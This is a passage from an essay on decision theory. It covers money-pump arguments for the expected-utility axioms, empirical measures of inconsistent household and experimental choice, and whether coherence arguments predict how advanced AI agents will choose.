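|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Second lottery | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| Third lottery | $1M | $1M | nothing |
| Fourth lottery | nothing | $5M | nothing |

Many people prefer the first lottery to the second, because they would rather have $1M for certain than run a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer the fourth to the third, since they will probably get nothing either way and $5M is a much better prize. But the third and fourth lotteries are the first and second with the shared 89% chance of $1M replaced by an 89% chance of nothing.

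No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who prefers the first lottery to the second has u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.89 × u($1M), so 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M). Someone who prefers the fourth lottery to the third has 0.10 × u($5M) > 0.11 × u($1M), which is the reverse. Ordinary caution about money doesn't explain the pattern, because a utility function can already assign much less value to the fifth million than to the first.

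Daniel Ellsberg found a similar pattern when people don't know the probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. But they also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow also wins in both.

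These preferences don't contradict independence directly. In Allais's case, the lotteries in each pair differ only in the first two columns, where one offers a certain $1M and the other a 10/11 chance of $5M. Under independence, anyone who prefers the certain million to that gamble must prefer the third lottery to the fourth, and anyone who prefers the gamble must prefer the second to the first. But a person with the Allais preferences may prefer neither, and the axiom then doesn't apply. Gustafsson therefore targets these preferences with a separate rule, under which changing the shared part of two lotteries must not reverse a preference between them.

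### Pumping the Allais preferences

Suppose an agent with these preferences holds a ticket that gives it the third lottery if a fair coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. Overall, the agent has a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing.

A trader asks for one small fee to leave the ticket alone. If the agent refuses, the coin is tossed and the trader proposes a swap that costs two fees. After heads he offers the fourth lottery for the third, and after tails the first for the second. If the fees are small enough, the agent will accept either swap.

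But these exchanges don't improve its overall chances. A 50% chance of the fourth lottery and a 50% chance of the first also give a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. So if the agent refuses to pay at the start, it will have the same chances as before but will have paid two fees. It does better to pay one fee immediately, so it pays for a ticket it could have kept for free.

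The agent must prefer losing one fee to losing two when its chances are otherwise the same. Even someone who dislikes risk would find this hard to deny. Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

Her allies would do better to reject separability, as Machina does. On his view, how the agent ranks its remaining options still depends on the lottery it would have had if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that wanted to keep the whole ticket at the start can therefore keep the second lottery after tails and has no reason to pay. The mother with one treat had fairness as a reason to care about a toss that was over, but a gambler's reason is less obvious.

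### The independence pump

Gustafsson's pump for independence itself needs even weaker assumptions. It works against an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a chance of B to the same chance of A when both gambles otherwise give C.

For example, suppose a woman prefers a certain $1M to a coin toss for $3M, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3M to a two-in-three chance of $1M. She holds a ticket that gives her the coin toss if a die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, and nothing if it lands on 5 or 6. She therefore has a one-in-three chance of $3M.

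1. Before the roll, the trader asks for a dollar to leave her alone.
2. If she refuses and rolls a 5 or 6, she gets nothing and the dealing ends.
3. If she refuses and rolls anything else, the trader offers her $1M in place of the coin toss.

She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take the million because she prefers it to the coin toss. Refusing to pay the dollar would therefore leave her with a two-in-three chance of $1M. She prefers a one-in-three chance of $3M, even if it costs her a dollar, so she pays. However the die and the coin land, she ends up a dollar poorer than if she had refused both offers.

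The pump resembles the one in the dean's office, since she pays the trader to stop her later self from accepting an offer. It relies on most of the same assumptions, including backward induction and separability, and also requires her to value a two-stage gamble the same as a one-stage gamble with the same chances.

Johanna Thoma questions whether one theory of rationality can justify both judging the woman by her original options and having her predict her later choices. If rationality means pursuing what she most wants at each moment, she should take the million when the trader offers it, but if it means doing well by her preferences among her original prospects, she should keep the coin toss. Thoma argues that neither standard supports the whole argument.

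Gustafsson replies that we can accept both standards, because they never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser. If the woman's preferences force her to violate one of them, this counts against her preferences. His reply works only if we have reason to accept both standards. Someone who thinks that only present preferences matter can say that the woman does as well as she can at each step.

Thornley's rule doesn't help her either. It forbids her to choose anything she ranks below an option she has turned down. If she refuses to pay the dollar, she has turned down only a one-in-three chance of $3M minus a dollar. She prefers a certain million to that, so the rule allows her to take the million.

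One of his readers also noticed that the rule can forbid every remaining option after bad luck. Suppose someone turns down a certain $10 for a coin toss between $30 and nothing, and loses. She can now choose between a dollar and nothing. Both are worse than the $10 she turned down, so the rule as worded forbids both. A rule that compares only the plans she can still carry out, such as Petersen's, would let her take the dollar.

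### From no reversals to full independence

The pump establishes only that an agent who prefers A to B must not reverse that preference when the same chance of C is added to both. Expected utility theory requires the agent to still strictly prefer the gamble with A. Gustafsson notes that the weaker requirement cannot replace the stronger one among the four axioms.

Suppose the woman prefers $1M to the coin toss for $3M, but is indifferent between a two-in-three chance of $1M and a one-in-three chance of $3M. Taking a cent off the million turns this into a reversal. If losing a cent matters little enough to her, she still prefers the slightly smaller prize to the coin toss. But she prefers a two-in-three chance of the full million to the same chance of the smaller prize. By transitivity, she also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3M to that chance of the smaller prize, so the pump works.

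If she instead had a preferential gap between the two tickets, the gap might remain after taking off a cent, and the method would then fail. Gustafsson needs completeness to rule out this case.

### Why continuity is only nearly a pump

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that any chance of one, however tiny, decides the choice. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar.

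Suppose she has a gamble that will almost certainly give her two candy bars but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of death. A trader offers to remove the danger for ten cents. She prefers two bars minus ten cents to one bar, and one bar to any gamble that might kill her, so she pays. She would still pay ten cents if the chance of death were one in a trillion. She pays at a rate of $100 million per death avoided in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

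The trader can make the chance as small as he likes and still collect his ten cents, but he can't make it zero, because she would then have nothing to pay him for. He must always accept some chance of having to give her something she values, in this case her life. The dean accepted no such chance, so this is only nearly a money pump.

In the opposite case, an agent prefers any chance of some wonderful prize to a certain, more modest one. It will pay a fixed sum for a ticket that almost never wins, and the trader again has to accept a tiny chance of handing over the prize. One might defend this agent by supposing that the prize is infinitely valuable to it, but Gustafsson answers that it should then pay any finite amount for the smallest improvement in its chances, which he finds fanatical.

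To complete the argument, he has to assume that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for something that is arbitrarily likely to make no difference. He admits that this may be less plausible than the corresponding principle about paying for nothing, but he still finds it compelling. I think the difference is considerable, because the person who fears death does get what she pays for. If she makes a mistake, it is that she pays too much.

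An agent that violates only continuity can still rank gambles consistently. For example, it might compare them first by the chance of survival and use candy bars only to break ties. Representing these preferences takes two utility scales, one with priority over the other, instead of a single scale.

### What depends on completeness

Gustafsson argues in stages, so a reader who rejects his money pump against preferential gaps has to check which of his other arguments still hold.

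| Requirement | Needs completeness? | Other axioms it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| No circle of strict preferences | No | None |
| No circle that mixes indifference with strict preference | No | None |
| No reversal when the shared part of two lotteries changes, as in Allais's case | No | None |
| No reversal when the same chance of a third lottery is added | No | None |
| Transitivity of strict preference | Yes | None |
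| Full transitivity | Yes | None |
| Independence in the form expected utility theory needs | Yes | Transitivity |
| Continuity | Yes | Transitivity and independence |

Thornley argues that if completeness fails, money pumps have not established transitivity, independence or continuity. The last four rows bear him out.

But the first four rows don't depend on whether preferential gaps are permissible. Either way, a trader can pump the dean's candidate, the person with the Allais preferences and the woman with the ticket for $3M. The pump against gaps needs extra premises, so one can consistently accept the first four rows and reject the rest.

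The surviving requirements are much weaker than expected utility theory, and too weak even to make an agent behave like a committee of expected-utility maximisers with vetoes. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1M to a coin toss for $3M, but has a gap between a two-in-three chance of the $1M and a two-in-three chance of the coin toss. This isn't a reversal, so the requirements in the first four rows allow it. No such committee could have these preferences, because members who all prefer the $1M to the coin toss would also all prefer the two-in-three chance of the $1M.

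An agent also doesn't need a single utility function to be sensible about risk. Francis and Gustafsson describe someone choosing between two job offers. One pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The other gives an equal chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. She may be unable to rank the first offer against either result of the second. But if each extra dollar is worth the same to her as the last, and so is each extra day, she should still take the first offer, because the second averages only $150,000 and 30 days. A committee with one member who cares about money and another who cares about vacation would also choose the first offer.

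### The theorems behind the claim

Writers on artificial intelligence have often claimed that mathematical theorems, rather than arguments with disputable premises, show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley went through the theorems they cite:

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves | Does loss appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Known probabilities | An agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if and only if it satisfies the four axioms | No |
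| Savage | Axioms for preferences among acts, including completeness, but no given probabilities | The agent acts as if it had both probabilities and utilities, and maximised expected utility | No |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences among actions in each possible set of circumstances | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no circumstances | Yes |
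| Dutch book theorems | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | It can be led into a sure loss if and only if those beliefs break the laws of probability | Yes |
| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | Those beliefs behave like probabilities | No |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent that violates one of the four axioms doesn't maximise expected utility, but not that it will lose anything. Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, has the same limitation. So does a similar theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey.

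The Dutch book theorems do concern loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. A related theorem covers how she changes her beliefs when she learns something new.

But these theorems concern beliefs, not preferences. The dean's candidate has no false or inconsistent beliefs about his contracts, yet he still loses $60. Someone with the Allais preferences may likewise know the probabilities exactly. Cox's theorem is even less relevant, because it deals only with beliefs and doesn't involve bets.

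The complete class theorem comes closest to what is needed. Suppose a walker must decide what to take before she knows the weather, and values the results like this:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 4 | 1 |
| Raincoat | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Coin toss between umbrella and nothing | 2 | 3 |

The coin toss gives her a better average result than the raincoat whether or not it rains, so the raincoat is dominated. The raincoat is also never the best choice, whatever the chance of rain, because it does at least as well as the umbrella only if that chance is 25% or less, and at least as well as taking nothing only if it is 75% or more. The umbrella and taking nothing are each best for some probabilities, and neither is dominated.

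This connects avoiding loss with maximising expected utility, but we could fill in the table only because the walker can rank the results in each column. Suppose that, if it rained, one policy would give the owner of the egg her egg and another would give her the wedding album. She has a gap between them, so we can't give each a number that captures her preferences. The theorem assumes that she has no such gap, so it doesn't apply to her and can't show that her gap would lead to a dominated strategy.

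### Omohundro's derivation

The claim that avoiding loss is enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximiser seems to go back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems which improve themselves converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he reasoned that whether a system starts as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem prover, improving itself means removing irrationalities and vulnerabilities, the places where it could suffer loss or even death. He concluded that all such systems end up as rational economic agents.

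In 2007, Omohundro presented his result as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, derived from an absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Omohundro (2008) used this derivation to argue that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully.

Thornley finds two main gaps in the derivation. The first is that Omohundro ignores completeness, so he treats acyclic preferences as transitive, and transitive preferences as ranking every pair of options. The pizza committee is a counterexample to the second step, since its preferences are transitive but do not rank every pair. Nobody can money-pump the committee, so a system that improved itself only by removing vulnerabilities to money pumps could stop with incomplete preferences.

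The second gap is continuity, which Omohundro also leaves out. He describes his very brief argument about gambles with known probabilities as a simpler version of one Green published in 1987. But Green assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except independence, and claimed only a "qualified bolstering" of the case for that one, so Green's argument can't supply the missing axioms.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

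In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley defines a coherence theorem as one which proves that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as an expected-utility maximiser, and he concludes that none exists. None of the theorems in the table fits his definition.

Some readers thought the title was wrong. On the page where Thornley published his argument, one critic objected that these are real theorems and plainly relevant to whether an agent is coherent. By the same reasoning, he said, one could deny that there are any theorems showing that a perfect voting system is impossible. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of a few reasonable-looking conditions. His result is a theorem even if one doubts the conditions.

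Other critics preferred a broader definition, which they credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this definition, a coherence theorem shows that if an agent avoids a particular way of harming itself, we can view it as consistent in a particular way. Thornley replied that the argument about AI needs a theorem in which the harm is pursuing a dominated strategy and the consistency is expected-utility maximisation, and that no such theorem exists. Theorems about other harms or other kinds of consistency may exist, but they wouldn't support the conclusion that the agent maximises expected utility.

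The first critic also accused Thornley of attacking a position that nobody holds. The critic argued that a very powerful system could maximise expected utility in everything except one trivial matter that never came up, so surely nobody thinks every advanced system must have a utility function. Thornley answered that he was denying the weaker claim that a system without a utility function would be liable to pursue a dominated strategy in some possible situation. An agent with gaps in its preferences and a suitable rule for choosing can avoid dominated strategies in every possible situation.

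Another critic thought that excluding agents with preferential gaps from the complete class theorem was too easy, since one could equally say that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock because a rock has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, doesn't look like an expected-utility maximiser and still avoids domination. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent among everything, which would make its preferences complete. He offered the example of an agent, as powerful as you like, that prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. This meets the challenge about preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such an agent or that it would be useful.

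I think the critics are right about Thornley's title, since most people would call the complete class theorem a theorem about coherence. But the comparison with Arrow's theorem supports his main point. Anyone who uses the complete class theorem against an agent with gaps in its preferences has to defend completeness by some other argument, just as they would have to defend Arrow's conditions to use his theorem against a voting system.

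## How is the cost of inconsistent choice measured in people and households?

Gustafsson can stipulate what the dean's candidate prefers, but economists who study real households have to infer preferences from purchases. They do so by looking at what else a shopper could have bought with the same money.

Suppose a shopper buys four packets of coffee and two of tea in a week when coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys two packets of coffee and four of tea.

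| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $2 | $1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | $10 | $8 |
| Second week | $1 | $2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | $10 | $8 |

In the first week she could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining $2 on something extra. If she always prefers more to less, she must prefer the basket she bought. By the same reasoning, her choice in the second week implies that she prefers the other one, so her preferences are circular.

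Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. A purchase reveals that the shopper ranks her basket at least as high as any other she could have afforded, and strictly above any that would have cost less. Her purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference if no chain of these comparisons that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function fits all of a shopper's purchases if and only if they satisfy this axiom.

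The inference needs an assumption about the consumer's budget. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2025) explains that researchers see what she bought and at what prices, but not how much she could have spent. Researchers usually assume she spent everything she had available.

Purchases or choices without a cycle can still break stronger rules. In an example from Caradonna and Chambers, someone prefers wine today to socks today, socks tomorrow to wine in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow. These preferences contain no cycle, but one appears if we also require that delaying both gifts by the same time never changes her ranking. She must then prefer wine to socks when both arrive tomorrow and when both arrive in two days, and either preference completes a cycle. Passing Afriat's test therefore shows only that some ranking fits the choices, and that ranking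 may still violate independence or any other additional axiom.

### From a cycle to a sum of money

A trader who knew the coffee drinker's purchases in advance could profit from them. He starts with four packets of coffee and two of tea. In the first week he sells her these for $10 and buys the other basket in the shop for $8. In the second week he sells her that basket for $10 and restocks his original basket from the shop for $8. He ends with the same goods and $4 more.

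Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this profit into a measure of inconsistency. For a cycle of n purchases, let p<sub>k</sub> be the prices at the kth purchase and x<sub>k</sub> the basket bought, and write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. The money pump index is

Σ p<sub>k</sub>·(x<sub>k</sub> − x<sub>k+1</sub>) / Σ p<sub>k</sub>·x<sub>k</sub>,

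where the basket after the last one is the first. The top line adds up how much more each basket cost than the next one would have cost at the same prices. The bottom line is total spending around the cycle. For the coffee drinker, the index is (2 + 2)/20, or 0.2.

The trader is imaginary, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether real traders would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. But the shopper loses money even without him. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, point out that a consumer whose purchases contain a money pump could have bought the same baskets for less by changing when she bought each one. The coffee drinker could have bought both her baskets for $16 by swapping the weeks.

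Afriat had earlier proposed a different measure, often called the efficiency index. We choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count a basket as preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e discards comparisons in which the saving was small. The index is the highest value of e at which no cycle remains. If e is 0.9, the coffee drinker's cycle remains, because $8 is less than 90% of $10. If e is 0.8, the other basket is no longer strictly cheaper than e times her spending in either week, so the cycle disappears. Her efficiency index is therefore 0.8, which we can read as a tolerance for wasting 20% of her budget.

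Both measures of waste are 20% here, but they can differ. If coffee had cost 50 cents and tea $2.25 in the second week, her second basket would still have cost $10, but the first would have cost only $6.50. The money pump index would rise to (2 + 3.50)/20, or 0.275. Afriat's index would stay at 0.8, because removing the first week's comparison, the weaker of the two, is enough to break the cycle.

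Echenique and colleagues construct a case in which the money pump index and Afriat's index differ sharply. With one choice of numbers, a shopper makes three purchases costing 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. At the prices of each purchase, the next basket in the cycle would have cost 10 cents, 10 cents and 1 cent, respectively. The money pump index is 99/120, or about 0.83. But the first two comparisons involve no saving, so any reduction in e breaks the cycle, and Afriat's index is 1, the score for perfectly consistent choices.

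### Inconsistency at the supermarket

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's food purchases by brand and divided them into 26 four-week periods.

Of these households, 396 violated the axiom, and for 395 of them, two periods were enough to show it. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 out of $213 in typical monthly food spending. The waste in these violations, measured by Afriat's index, averaged less than 3%.

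The index measures the 6% loss as a share of spending in the periods that form a cycle, not of a household's whole food budget. A typical inconsistent household had only two violations among the 325 possible pairs of periods. If the two pairs don't overlap, they cover four periods, and 6% of four periods' spending is less than 1% of what a household with steady spending paid for food over the two years.

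Even this loss may come partly from errors in the recorded prices. The researchers used shelf prices, but some customers had coupons. To test whether this could explain the violations, they assumed random errors in the recorded prices with a standard deviation of 1.11 cents per unit, which matched the coupon discounts they observed. With errors of that size, every violation was small enough to be compatible with consistent choice. About 5% of the violations became too large only when the researchers cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size.

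This is weaker evidence for consistency than it may seem. The authors acknowledge that their test's design makes it too likely to miss inconsistency. The test also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to the household in each period. So the data are compatible with consistent shoppers and imperfect price records, but also with shoppers who make small mistakes.

A comparison with random shopping is inconclusive. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided the same budgets among goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated the axiom, far fewer than among the real households. They attribute this result to a flaw in the benchmark, since random choices can look very much like consistent ones, but they know of no better model of irrational shopping.

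They also found that poorer and smaller households made costlier violations. They report the same of older and less educated households, but these differences are not statistically significant in their regressions.

### Which cycles to count

Twenty-six periods allow about 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four purchases. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the average over cycles of every length. The method puts the 26 periods in a random order and draws 625 cycles from it, one for every pair of periods and one for every run of three or more consecutive periods. Short cycles turn up more often than long ones across all possible orders, so each short cycle is given less weight. Repeating this for about 1,200 random orders is enough for most households.

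On the same supermarket data, Kader obtains an average index of 0.0607, compared with 0.0610 from the short cycles alone, so the original shortcut made almost no difference. The sampling would work badly for a household whose only violations were very long cycles, because a random order would rarely contain one, but shoppers' violations are mostly short.

An average over cycles can also rise when choices become more consistent, a drawback that Kader's method shares. Lanier and colleagues describe a shopper whose three purchases form four cycles, worth $2, $1, $2 and $1 to a trader, or $1.50 on average. A tiny change in her third purchase removes the two $1 cycles, which raises the average to $2.

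They propose measuring the most that a trader could extract in total without losing money in any round, which is $2 both before and after the change. They prove that this sum also measures waste. Whatever utility function we attribute to the shopper, she could have achieved the same total utility for at least that much less, without spending more in any period than she did. This sum therefore measures what inconsistency costs better than the average does.

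### Could the waste be half the budget?

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, that Danish households waste almost half of their day-to-day consumption budget. It uses 2015 purchases by 1,664 households, recorded by day and barcode rather than by month and brand.

Crawford and Pless prefer the finer data because people choose particular items, not brands or categories. Combining items requires the assumption that preferences within a group don't depend on what else the household buys, and if that is false, the grouping can distort the result. But the finer data lack 98% of the prices for the average household, because there is no transaction to show an item's price when nobody in the household buys it. An estimate of waste depends on what the other baskets would have cost, so it must depend heavily on how researchers handle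 the missing prices.

Shoppers who reported stress or anxiety made more consistent choices than others in similar material circumstances. The paper suggests that worry makes people pay more attention to prices, and argues that the measure reflects something real because an artefact of detailed data would not vary with people's feelings in this way. The pattern is a reason to think that the scores aren't just noise, but it doesn't show whether the waste is closer to half the budget or to a few per cent.

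### Consistency in experiments

Experiments avoid the problems of coupons and missing prices because the researcher sets the prices and the budget. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large experiment in the Netherlands. The blog post *Who is rational?* (2011) gives the sample as 1,182 households. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a red account and a blue account, and a computer varied the rate at which they could trade tokens between the two. In the standard version of this task, only one account, chosen at random, pays out, so a participant can gamble on the cheaper account or play safe by holding some tokens in each.

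The average score on Afriat's index was 0.881. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report that men were more consistent than women, and younger participants more consistent than older ones. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, and the link held when Choi and colleagues accounted for income, education, family structure and risk tolerance. This doesn't show that inconsistency made people poorer, since a habit such as paying careful attention could improve both their scores and their finances.

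If consistency were a general ability, people who chose consistently in such an experiment would also shop consistently. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The study used two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases and invited the same people to make 22 choices in a task like the Dutch one.

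The average efficiency score was almost the same in the experiment (0.941) and the supermarket (0.946), but there was no correlation between a person's two scores. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation when they used the money pump index or two other measures. The type of decision explains only part of this lack of correlation. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores for dividing money between risky accounts had a correlation of 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger, and 0.31 with scores for dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes. Within the supermarket, scores for different foods or different years had correlations below 0.2.

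Groups with the same average score can also behave differently. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's budget divisions among the rounds and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment, 77% of people passed this test, compared with only 23% in the supermarket. Many shoppers therefore had high scores that they could have got by making the same budget divisions in a random order.

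The experimental scores may not reflect a stable ranking either. About a quarter of the participants in the second experiment chose options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar, and people who did this with risky accounts were more than twice as likely to do it when sharing money. Someone following a rule of thumb like this can make consistent choices in a simple task without comparing the options.

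In the Chinese sample, consistency in the experiment did not correlate with consistency at the supermarket, which makes it hard to use either score to predict how someone will choose elsewhere. The Dutch scores did predict wealth, however, so they seem to measure something that matters outside the experiment.

### Taking people's money

None of these studies ran a money pump on anyone, but some experimenters have done so with people who show preference reversals. Such a person chooses a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but puts a higher price on the second bet. Suppose she prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $6, lets her exchange it for the safer bet, and buys that from her for $4. She ends up with neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

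*Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) found that trades exploiting preference reversals made the reversals smaller but not less frequent. *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) found that reversals became much rarer after a few rounds of losses. Both results suggest that people who lose money in these trades learn to lose less. They don't establish that people's preferences became consistent, because a participant can protect herself by naming prices that are closer together without changing how she feels about the bets.

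Some of the improvement may also come from practice. Chen and colleagues took no money from their participants, yet the average efficiency score rose from 0.967 in the first half of the experiment to 0.981 in the second. To separate the effect of losing money from the effect of practice, a study would have to compare people who lost money with others who made as many choices and lost none.

### Are the cycles just noise?

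People sometimes choose differently when they face the same options again, so a single cycle may be a slip. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to rule this out by repeating each choice many times. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4, with the chance rising slightly and the prize falling slightly at each step. He showed the chances as sections of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win.

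Some students usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when comparing the first gamble with the last. Their usual choices therefore formed a cycle. Tversky had selected these students beforehand because they seemed inclined to choose this way, so his results can't be used to estimate how common such cycles are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that the choices a person makes most often can form a cycle even if she has a consistent ranking every time she chooses. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with one person's changing moods in place of the three committee members. If she uses each member's ranking for gambles A, B and C a third of the time, she will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

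They therefore asked whether some mixture of consistent rankings could explain how often each person chose each gamble. If one can, then for any three options A, B and C, the chance of choosing A over B plus the chance of choosing B over C exceeds the chance of choosing A over C by at most one. Data from earlier experiments and a new one of their own mostly fit the model.

But a good fit doesn't show that her rankings were consistent on each occasion. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on two-thirds of occasions, and the reverse on the others, would make each choice exactly as often as the woman with three moods. To tell the two apart, we would need to know which choices each person made on the same occasion, not just how often they made each one.

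A person with changing moods is still vulnerable to a trader who can tell which mood she is in, because he can make each offer when she will accept it.

### Changed tastes and hidden circumstances

Purchases spread over two years raise the same difficulty, since people's tastes may change over that period. If a household has different preferences in summer and winter, even a small change in prices between the seasons can produce a cycle.

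Echenique and colleagues used purchases of ice cream to test whether seasonal tastes could explain the violations. If they could, pairing a summer period with a winter one should have produced larger money pumps than pairing spring with winter. Instead, the summer-winter pumps averaged 1.52% of spending, and the spring-winter pumps averaged 2.16%. The researchers found no sign of changing preferences, but they acknowledged that price changes might have hidden them, since shops tend to charge less for foods when demand is highest.

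Chen and colleagues found seasonal changes in shoppers' preferences. A shopper's efficiency score fell by 0.012 when the researchers combined her spring and autumn purchases, and by 0.009 when they combined two random halves of the same purchases. The difference was too regular to be chance, but it is so small that seasonal change can explain only a little of the inconsistency. Shoppers seem to have favoured vegetables more in spring. They also had different preferences at mealtimes and when buying discounted goods.

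A trader could sometimes profit from a household whose choices are consistent. In an example from Lanier and colleagues, a shopper buys one each of two festive goods for $1 apiece in an ordinary week, and two of each for $2 apiece during the festival, when she wants more of them. She could have saved $2 by buying each basket in the other week. But she couldn't have afforded the larger basket with the $2 she spent in the ordinary week, so her purchases contain no revealed cycle, and one utility function fits both. The money pump index leaves out such cases because it counts only revealed cycles.

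The measure can't rule out every innocent explanation. A household that filled its cupboard with coffee last month may buy tea this month even if coffee is still cheap. The stock is a hidden state, like the city where Wentworth's traveller began his trip. Echenique and colleagues grouped purchases into four-week periods partly to reduce this problem, but a large stock can last longer.

A household's choices may also be inconsistent because it contains more than one person. Suppose a couple takes turns buying the coffee and tea in the first example. One partner always spends 80% of the money on coffee, and the other always spends 80% on tea. If the coffee lover shops in the first week and the tea lover in the second, they buy exactly the baskets in the table. Each partner's choices fit that partner's own utility function, but the couple's combined choices have a money pump index of 0.2.

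The couple could still have had both baskets for $4 less by shopping in the opposite order. The index therefore measures a real saving they missed, even though neither partner has inconsistent preferences. The scanner data used by Echenique and colleagues identify the household and the items but not who shopped, so an economist with those data could not distinguish this couple from one person with cyclic preferences.

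## Do these arguments predict how artificial agents will choose?

Many writers expect advanced AI systems to tolerate less of their own waste than a household does, which can waste a little of its food budget for years without changing how it shops. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argues that the kinds of consistency an agent needs to avoid defeating its own goals together amount to maximising expected utility.

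An agent can also waste resources without trading with anyone. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If he pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he saves 29 fewer lives for the same money. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to act roughly as if he put the same dollar value on every life.

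Suppose instead that Robert cares about both children and old people, but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. In March he saves two children with money that could have saved eight old people. In April he saves four old people with money that could have saved two children. If he had made the opposite choice both times, he would have saved just as many children and four more old people.

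Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But he suggests that if a powerful machine wastes resources only in ways too subtle for people to notice, it will still look consistent to us.

The forecast depends on four claims:

- An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can lose something for nothing.
- It will meet situations in which this happens, and the losses will be large enough to matter.
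- Training, competition or the agent's own changes to itself will remove the weakness.
- The repaired agent will have a single utility function, rather than some other way of avoiding the loss.

The arguments also apply only to agents with preferences that their own choices might thwart, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out.

### How much would an inconsistent system lose?

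The first claim is true of only some agents. A trader can pump an agent with cyclic preferences, but an agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated plans by following a suitable rule. An agent that violates continuity merely pays a lot for very little. For example, an AI might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed sum for any reduction in its probability, however small. A swindler couldn't easily take its money, because the AI would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the same sum would do more good elsewhere.

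Critics of the forecast also doubt that many agents will meet a money pump. The trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods. Someone who meets all these conditions could often take advantage of an agent that satisfies the axioms too, either by giving it false information, as fraudsters do, or by understanding the market better, as investors do.

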